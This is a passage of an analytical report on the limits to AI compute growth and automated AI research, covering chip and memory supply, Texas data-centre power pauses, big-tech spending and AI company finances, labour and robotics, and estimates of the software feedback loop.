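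Location can also add delay. TSMC can make its advanced chips in Arizona but not package them there, so it flies the wafers to Taiwan, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) describes. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but it won't raise production until the first half of 2028.

### Power, and the pause in Texas

Companies can build a data centre quickly. Amazon has done it in eight months, according to Patel. Electricity can be harder to get, and some people in the industry think it will limit AI before chips do.

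Patel disagrees. He adds 20 to 30 per cent to the chips' power draw to cover cooling and the power lost before it reaches them, so the 20 gigawatts or more of AI chips he expects this year need about 25 gigawatts of supply. The three big turbine makers can together build roughly 60 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, although AI companies get only some of these. A company that can't get a grid connection can buy turbines and generate its own power.

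This argument is good for the next few years but weaker for 2030, because 200 gigawatts of new chips a year would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of supply, over four times the turbine figure. Patel expects turbine makers and other power suppliers to expand, and turbines are easier to make than EUV machines, but a fourfold increase would still be hard to achieve.

Government action can also limit data centres' access to power, as in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, notes that this covered air permits. The order therefore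 also blocked the usual way round a slow grid, which is to burn gas on site.

Permits resumed on 16 November, but only one of the two pauses had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Some reports wrongly treated this as the end of the freeze. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had started approving connections again. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

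Headline figures for power requests greatly overstate the amount of compute at stake. Companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 127.9 in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 from its first study. (These add up to more than 474, presumably because the list had changed.) Even the top tier is nearly three quarters of the record demand.

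Projects with their own power and a committed customer have done better. Kern reports that six of the eight buildings at a large campus in Abilene, Texas, had been delivered by September, with a capacity of about 618 megawatts. SpaceX appears to have received the first permit after the pause.

### How the shortage has moved

The people who buy AI chips have complained about a different shortage almost every year:

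| Period | Main shortage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Packaging | TSMC added CoWoS capacity |
| 2025 | Power and data centres | Companies bought turbines and built their own supply |
| March 2026 | 3-nanometre wafers, memory and cleanrooms | TSMC moved wafers from phones to AI, and memory makers began new fabs |
| July to October 2026 | Advanced wafers, memory and packaging | TSMC planned to roughly double CoWoS output, and ASML raised its plans |
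| 2027 (forecast) | Memory, according to SK Hynix | New fabs from late 2027 |
| 2028 or 2029 (forecast) | EUV machines, according to Patel | More capacity at ASML and Zeiss |

The first two rows come from the Dwarkesh Podcast. They fit Patel's explanation that investment quickly removes bottlenecks at stages with short lead times, which leaves the slower stages as the limit. Packaging and power capacity take less time to add than fabs, and fabs take less time than a new factory for EUV mirrors.

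The sequence is less tidy than that explanation suggests. Packaging was the main complaint in about 2024. Even after large investments, it is short again in 2026 because the supply of chips grew and the packages got bigger. ASML warned in October that it can't meet all demand in 2027, and that warning came a little earlier than Patel's date for EUV machines. The machines aren't yet the limit on chips, since some of the fabs that will hold them aren't finished.

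Buyers can be short of several things at once, so it helps to compare the stages in a common unit, such as gigawatts of AI chips. The podcast's host guessed, without checking, that TSMC makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. If 60 per cent go to AI, that is enough for about 20 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. The EUV machines in use at the start of 2026 could print nearly 80 gigawatts if they made only AI chips. The present limit is therefore more likely to be cleanrooms and the other equipment in them than EUV machines, as Patel also thinks.

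The best evidence that chip supply limits growth before power does comes from Google. Patel says that Google had data centres ready but too few of its own chips to fill them, so it had to install Nvidia's. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer only about 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. In Texas, power may be the tighter limit, and a company could have a warehouse full of chips while it waits for a grid connection.

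Worldwide, advanced chips and memory look scarcer relative to demand than power does in late 2026. Confidence in this judgement is moderate, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the scarce goods and from an analyst who sells data about them. The situation could change quickly if more places follow Texas in halting new data centre permits. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

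### What could relax each limit

AI research labour can ease a limit directly when the remedy is a better design. Chip design offers the largest gains, because a chip that does more work per wafer reduces the need for wafers, EUV passes and electricity. Patel compared two generations of Nvidia chips made on what he treats as the same process. The newer one ran some AI models about 20 times better at a particular speed, although its raw calculating speed was only two or three times higher. Much of the remaining improvement came from faster connections between chips. The comparison suggests that better design can bring large gains without a new fab, although the 20-fold figure is a favourable case.

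Other designs could each help at a single stage. Intel's EMIB-T packaging connects chips with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, and Taiwanese analysts expect it to supply the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by about the end of the decade. This would store far more data for each EUV pass, but they would have to refit their fabs first.

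Some substitutions reduce performance too much. Replacing scarce HBM with ordinary memory would provide about four times as much capacity per wafer, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Along the same stretch of a chip's edge, HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second and ordinary memory at most about 0.13.

Elsewhere, more output needs more equipment. Zeiss needs measuring machines for its mirrors, memory makers need cleanrooms, and packaging plants need test equipment. AI might help engineers get more from what they already have, as software upgrades do for ASML's machines, but growth beyond that requires building more.

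Permits and export rules follow neither pattern. Export controls keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, no matter how many it can make. ERCOT stopped approving grid connections within a day of the governor's order, and it could start again just as quickly. A forecaster can estimate when Zeiss will finish a building, but when a data centre in Texas gets power may depend on what Hinojosa and the legislature do next year.

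## Whether money and workers can keep up

The economic loop in the growth condition depends on money from customers and investors. It also depends on people to build the fabs and data centres, at least until robots can build them.

### Who pays for the chips

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet are among the largest buyers of AI chips. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site, reports that their capital expenditure (spending on lasting things such as servers and buildings) was $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $515 billion for the same nine months of 2026, apparently because he includes equipment that the companies lease. He says they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion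 in the whole year. Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

The four companies used to fund this spending easily from their other businesses. Their cash from operations exceeded their capital expenditure by $144.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but by only $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares and are selling securities to raise money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

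Investors have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13 per cent after its third-quarter results. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* nevertheless expects spending to stay high, because the companies regard compute as essential to competing and demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft made the only cut in the autumn plans, lowering its spending forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money.

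Much of this money comes from outside the loop. When Alphabet buys AI chips with profits from search advertising, or Meta buys them with money from bonds sold to pension funds, compute grows without revenue from AI paying for it. Acceleration can sustain itself only if revenue from AI eventually pays for the chips, so anyone who measures the loop's strength by the growth of capital expenditure will overestimate it.

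### What customers pay and what investors advance

The two sources of money are easier to tell apart in the accounts of companies that sell little except AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. OpenAI's 2025 accounts leaked to the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as reported figures, not official filings. The last column of this table divides revenue by operating costs.

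| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |

The Anthropic rows use figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In 2025, investors covered nearly two thirds of the costs at both companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered almost all of its costs, which is the best evidence so far that the economic loop can fund itself.

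Revenue also grew faster than compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The gap is smaller across the leading AI companies, whose compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, according to 80,000 Hours. Algorithms improved over the same period and many businesses were trying AI for the first time, so these figures don't show that the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is above one. Nobody knows how much revenue would have grown from the extra compute alone.

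Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it now uses. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70 per cent). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at about $800 billion. At its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, Anthropic would need nine and a half years of revenue to cover the part it can't cancel. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion, but he also notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter. Its investors are partly betting on the feedback loop, because, as Mowshowitz notes, its business plan depends on AI that improves AI.

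Adding up AI revenue across the industry can overstate how much customers spend. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the AI revenue they report may be their own money coming back. Money from Anthropic's customers can also be counted twice, once as Anthropic's revenue and again as Google's when Anthropic spends it on computing power.

### A trillion-dollar gap is less alarming than it sounds

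*The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies have spent on AI since 2024 and what they have earned from it. The economists warned that investors may lose patience, because many of the chips lose their value after about five years.

A gap of that size would appear even if the investments were good ones. Suppose the companies spent $250 billion in 2024, $410 billion in 2025 and $730 billion in 2026, and each year's purchases bring in 30 per cent of their cost (an invented figure) every year for five years, starting the year after. The purchases would eventually return one and a half times their cost, but by the end of 2026 the companies would have spent $1,390 billion and received only $273 billion, a gap of more than $1.1 trillion. When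 spending grows this quickly, it runs far ahead of the income it produces, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the spending will pay off.

Peck also reports that AI revenue would have to grow three- or fourfold every year for about a decade to justify the spending. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue about 59,000 times, so the economists presumably mean that revenue must rise to three or four times its present level and stay there, which is hard but conceivable. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic about the eventual return, but it also finds that AI revenue is still below what the companies need to break even.

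### What a fab costs

The price of an advanced fab has risen steeply. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it expected to spend $12 billion. By April 2024 it planned three fabs there for more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The later fabs will make more advanced chips, so part of the increase buys a better product. Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years.

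But $22 billion is no longer much money to the companies that buy the chips. The four cloud companies spend $730 billion a year, or $22 billion every 11 days.

Chipmakers commit far less than their customers do. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025 and, in January, planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. The midpoint would be an increase of 32 per cent, while the cloud companies' spending is rising by nearly 80 per cent. Even $60 billion would be an increase of only 47 per cent. TSMC has reason to be careful, because a chipmaker that builds too many fabs owns them for decades, whereas a cloud company that buys too many chips can stop buying within a year or so.

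For the next few years, then, capital seems to limit chip supply mainly because someone has to take the risk of building new fabs. A customer could take on that risk by paying for a fab in advance or guaranteeing to buy its output, but the fab would still take years to build.

### If spending triples every year

World output sets a more distant limit on spending. A rough calculation can use the four companies' planned $730 billion as the base for 2026 and assume that world output is $125 trillion that year and grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation. The base includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out other large buyers such as SpaceX, but these errors partly cancel out.

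The share of world output after n years is

0.584% × (g/1.05)^n,

where g is the factor by which spending grows each year. If g is 3, the share goes as follows:

| Year | Spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $2.2 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2028 | $6.6 trillion | 4.8% |
| 2029 | $19.7 trillion | 13.6% |
| 2030 | $59.1 trillion | 38.9% |

On the tripling path, the four companies' spending would pass 1 per cent of world output in 2027, and both 5 and 10 per cent in 2029. By 2030 it would exceed all the world's current investment in buildings, machines and roads, which is about a quarter of output. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, in a draft for the Brookings Institution that Peck cites, estimates that the whole AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032. That would be a larger share of output than America's railways or electric grid took. If their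 spending kept tripling, the four companies alone would spend nearly $10.3 trillion by the end of 2028.

Tripling every year is faster than companies currently plan. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 1.6 times this year's plans, according to LaC News24. At that pace, spending would pass 1 per cent of world output in 2028, 5 per cent in 2032 and 10 per cent in 2033. If it doubled every year, it would pass those marks in 2027, 2030 and 2031. Even tripling would bring the 10 per cent mark forward by only four years compared with 1.6-fold growth.

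AI could push the limit back by making the world economy grow faster. If it doesn't, and spending levels off at 10 per cent of output, spending can then grow by only 5 per cent a year. If chips still improve by 35 per cent a year for the same money, compute multiplies by about 1.4 each year, down from four while spending was tripling, and doubles every two years.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to AI

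*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. It bases the slowdown on OpenAI's spending forecasts rather than on a limit on world output, but the method works for either.

Their measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. More compute raises it in two ways. A company can train a larger model, and it can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. In their model,

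growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent, and r, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithms improve when a company runs one per cent more experiments. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for r from other work, so one per cent more research compute raises the time horizon by about 0.89 per cent.

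If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's forecasts imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person a month by 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years. In the example above, compute growth falls from two doublings a year to half a doubling, so the time horizon would grow a quarter as fast.

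Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off a little at the high end. If that levelling is real, the delays get longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

The main weakness is their stated assumption that research compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Under that assumption, AI that does research can't speed up progress without more chips, which rules out a software explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. Adding millions of AI researchers might change it a great deal. Their baseline is also out of date, because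 it assumes the time horizon doubles every seven months, while METR's figures since 2023 show it doubling in a little over four. Unless compute growth sped up by the same proportion, something besides compute contributed to the faster trend.

### Researchers

Money can also buy labour, though some kinds much faster than others. AI will probably replace researchers' work first. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, and that today's data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers if AI could do a mid-level engineer's job. It also estimated that AI had so far made researchers perhaps 3 to 30 per cent more productive. That may already be too low, because researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

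If AI does take over this work, the supply of research labour will depend mainly on chips. The workers in short supply would then be those who install and repair machines.

### Technicians, and the argument over Arizona

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, forecast with the consultancy Oxford Economics that the US chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. Technicians made up 39 per cent of the projected shortfall, and engineers and computer scientists made up the rest. The forecast comes from an industry that was asking the government to pay for training and admit more foreign graduates. Companies can fill more jobs by raising wages, but new technicians still need time to gain experience.

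TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best-known case of a labour shortage delaying a project. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told investors that Arizona had too few workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory. He said production would start in 2025 instead of 2024, and that TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

Arizona's building trades unions disputed this. They said the state had plenty of skilled workers, blamed the delay on TSMC's management, and accused the company of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and the use of foreign specialists. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, later gave another cause, complaining that nearly every step in Arizona needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

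Both sides may have been partly right. Phoenix had many good electricians and pipefitters, but few people anywhere in the United States had installed the latest chipmaking tools. The fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu's revised date. The shortage therefore seems to have delayed the fab by months, and TSMC relieved it by bringing in people who already had the skills. That works for one fab, but if Taiwan, Japan, Germany and the United States all build fabs at once, they will want the same technicians.

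### Builders and electricians

Data centres need many workers, though less specialised ones. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that American construction firms would need to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026. In a 2025 survey by another trade group, the Associated General Contractors of America, 92 per cent of firms that were hiring reported difficulty finding workers, and 45 per cent reported that shortages had delayed projects. Building firms have complained about shortages for years, and the survey covers schools and offices as well as data centres. The survey is decent evidence that labour shortages delay construction, but it doesn't show how many gigawatts of capacity the delays affect.

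An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so in the short run data-centre builders mostly hire electricians away from other work. This can hide a shortage for a while. Suppose data centres employ 5 per cent of electricians and their construction doubles every year (both figures are invented). They would need 10 per cent after one year, 40 per cent after three and 80 per cent after four. For the first couple of years, builders could attract enough electricians by paying well. After that, they would be competing for electricians needed in nearly every house, hospital and factory in the country.

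AI might make each worker more productive by planning the work, ordering parts in time and guiding beginners through unfamiliar jobs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) treats this as the first stage of a much larger change, and suggests that human workers under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That is very optimistic for a fab or a data centre, where deliveries, permits and tests take up much of the time.

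### The case for an industrial explosion

In Forethought's second stage, robots replace human physical labor and build more robots, along with the factories, power stations and chips they need. Today an owner who doubles the number of machines soon runs out of people to operate them. If the owner could manufacture workers too, doubling both factories and workers could about double output, including the output of new factories and workers. Growth would then compound quickly even without new inventions.

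Binder estimates the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which show how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each of 402 industries buys from the others to produce a given output. He adds robots and chips in place of workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put everything it made into expansion. He uses data and production methods from 2017.

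| Estimate | Main assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as 80,000 Hours reports it | General-purpose robots cost under $10,000 | 2.6 years |
| Binder | The economy reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| Binder, with construction delays | The same | Well under 2 years |
| Binder, with half of output reinvested | People consume the rest | 20 months |
| Forethought, robot factories | Today's physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking | About 1 year |
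| Forethought, nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that copy themselves | Days or weeks |

Epoch's doubling time is converted from its figure of 30 per cent growth a year. The nanotechnology estimate is far more speculative than the others. It relies on analogies with living cells and on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as production grows. The agreement among the estimates of roughly one to three years is more interesting, but those estimates aren't independent, because they all assume robots that can do nearly any physical job.

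The argument depends much more on what robots can do than on what they cost. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it runs around the clock. If it works at a third of human speed and spends half its time broken or charging, it pays for itself in about eight months, which most factory owners would still gladly accept.

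### What robots can do now

Robots can't yet build a fab. Binder's examples of what they can do now are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. He concedes that today's AI isn't close to doing everything a person can do, and his estimate starts only when it can. Chip factories already use machines to carry wafers between tools, so much of the remaining physical work is installation and repair. Each job is a little different, and a mistake can ruin an expensive machine.

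Robot output is also small. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of these repeat a fixed motion. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, they would take more than ten years to reach 20 million a year.

Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI reaching human level. That would require converting existing factories instead of waiting for robots to build new ones. Car factories already make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that they could make at least as many human-sized robots. If so, there is enough factory capacity to meet Binder's forecast. However, Binder also expects investors to compete fiercely for machinery and construction workers during the first years of such a boom, so the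 shortage of people to build fabs could get worse before robots relieved it.

### Materials, energy and permission

Erdil and Besiroglu demand that critics who cite a bottleneck say how much growth it would still allow, which is a useful test of the usual objections. Binder does this reasonably well for raw materials. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in his model, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would take closer to two years than one to double.

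Energy is a bigger obstacle at the start. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A data centre waiting for a grid connection would therefore benefit little from the first few years of the explosion.

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining task. But they would need the skills to do it, and a lorry driver who retrained to polish or check mirrors for lithography machines wouldn't be much help for several years.

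Those mirrors are also an example of how an average over 402 industries can mislead. Output can grow fast overall even if some factories take years to build, but someone has to start those factories early. If output doubles every year and an optics plant takes four years to expand, as Zeiss's did, an expansion started today must serve 16 times today's demand when it opens. A planner in a model can order that expansion, but Zeiss would have to bet that its market will grow to 16 times its current size. An industrial explosion could double the number of excavators in the world several times before it doubled the supply of EUV machines.

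Governments might ban an industrial explosion. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain because the factories would move to another state or country and make it rich. That is plausible for robots and solar panels, which many countries can make. But the few governments that already restrict ASML's exports could slow the chip part of the explosion almost everywhere.

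## Whether more compute speeds up research

The feedback loop closes only if an AI company can turn the compute from new servers into faster research. The company can train a larger model, run more experiments on AI itself, or run more AI systems as researchers at once. All of these help, but each extra chip tends to add less than the one before.

### What an extra chip can do

Each doubling of training compute makes models more capable by a fairly steady amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from Epoch's data implies that each doubling adds about 4.5 points. Each doubling also takes twice as many extra chips as the one before, so the gain per extra chip halves.

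Experiments can use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10 per cent for final training runs. (This is far from the ratio of one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed for the same year, perhaps because the two estimates sort the spending differently.)

Additional experiments yield less because a sensible team tests its most promising ideas first. A team can also run out of good ideas before it runs out of compute. METR (2026) interviewed two volunteers who had set many records for training a small language model quickly, and one said: "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

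Running more copies of an AI agent has a similar limit. METR compares the search for improvements to picking apples. If the agent can reach only the lower branches, a second copy will find few apples that the first missed.

Price is probably not the main obstacle. Redwood Research estimates that current models do the hardest tasks they can manage for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this percentage hasn't risen as models improved. Ord is more wary, because some of the growth in the length of tasks models can do may come from companies spending more on compute. Even if he is right, the cost of using a model could rise about 30-fold before people were cheaper.

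These uses of compute also depend on one another, since some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling the chips would then raise capability fourfold, to 400. If AI worked like this, software progress would stall without new chips, and the materials and chip links would matter much more. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever more chips. If chips ran short, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

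### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the software loop on its own, with the supply of compute held fixed. They multiply three elasticities:

returns to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to algorithms.

If the product is above one, AI software sustains its own acceleration.

One estimate of the returns to research is 1, meaning that one per cent more research effort yields about one per cent better algorithms. The estimate is based on algorithms and research inputs growing at about the same rate. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same ability, a threefold improvement in algorithms. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year.

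They put capability's response to algorithms at 6.5, the slope of ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute. This assumes that a one per cent better algorithm raises a model's score by as much as one per cent more compute does, which is 0.065 points.

The remaining elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

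Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. The loop gain is then

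1 × (ln 4)/16 × 6.5 = 0.56,

or roughly 0.6, so the software loop falls well short of sustaining itself.

The result changes a lot with other estimates that the same paper cites:

| Assumption changed | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
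| The same, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 0.39 |

The tenfold estimate alone would put the loop above the threshold. It covers every stage of making a model, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage. The baseline therefore compares part of the output with all of the research effort, which could understate the returns. The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, and it measures the output of staff, not of research as a whole. It also comes from people using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

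The response could also have risen recently even if it averages 9 per cent. As an invented example, suppose productivity grew by half over the first 12 points, then went from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 28 per cent, and the current loop gain would be about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising.

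Another of their formulas doesn't use staff surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the extra AI labour that one ECI point is worth. Older estimates put that extra labour at 15 to 30 per cent, so running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all research spending, and perhaps all of it, to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish that share. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, but the growth figure gives little indication of its current level.

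In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider its most uncertain part to be the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop could also pass the threshold only for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at speeding up a calculation that uses half the compute in a training run. Even if AI cut that calculation's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the rest.

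Even a loop gain of 0.56 makes new chips more valuable. One per cent more training compute would eventually have the effect of 1/(1 − 0.56) = 2.3 per cent more, because better models would help to find better algorithms. That holds only if the company also has enough compute to run the experiments.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If writing code takes 40 per cent of an engineer's time (an invented figure), making it eight times faster makes the engineer only about 1.5 times faster overall. Somebody also has to check the code, and Anthropic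 has found that human review is now a bottleneck.

The fourfold gain in the calibration is the median answer from a March 2026 poll that asked 130 research staff how much they would have produced without AI. That is hard for anyone to know, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, but warns that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

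Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they didn't save the company four years of research.

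Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

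However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, because research would be only 1.35 times faster if the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before. The findings also suggest steeply falling returns to adding AI researchers. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and if each had contributed even a small fraction as much as a human researcher, the pace would probably have more than doubled.

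OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, so supervision uses up some of the time the system is meant to save.

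AI seems weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list that result among the best evidence for acceleration, but do not mention that Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

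Agents can do much better when they have a clear goal. Anthropic asked them to find a way for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

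*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests better measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research budget between people and capital. The budget split would help supply the missing number in Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

### Agents against people on a speed record

The best outside evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR's two volunteers entered. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

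METR estimated that each further one per cent cut in training time takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. Surprisingly, this cost stayed about the same while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that the cost would stay so steady over a wider range.

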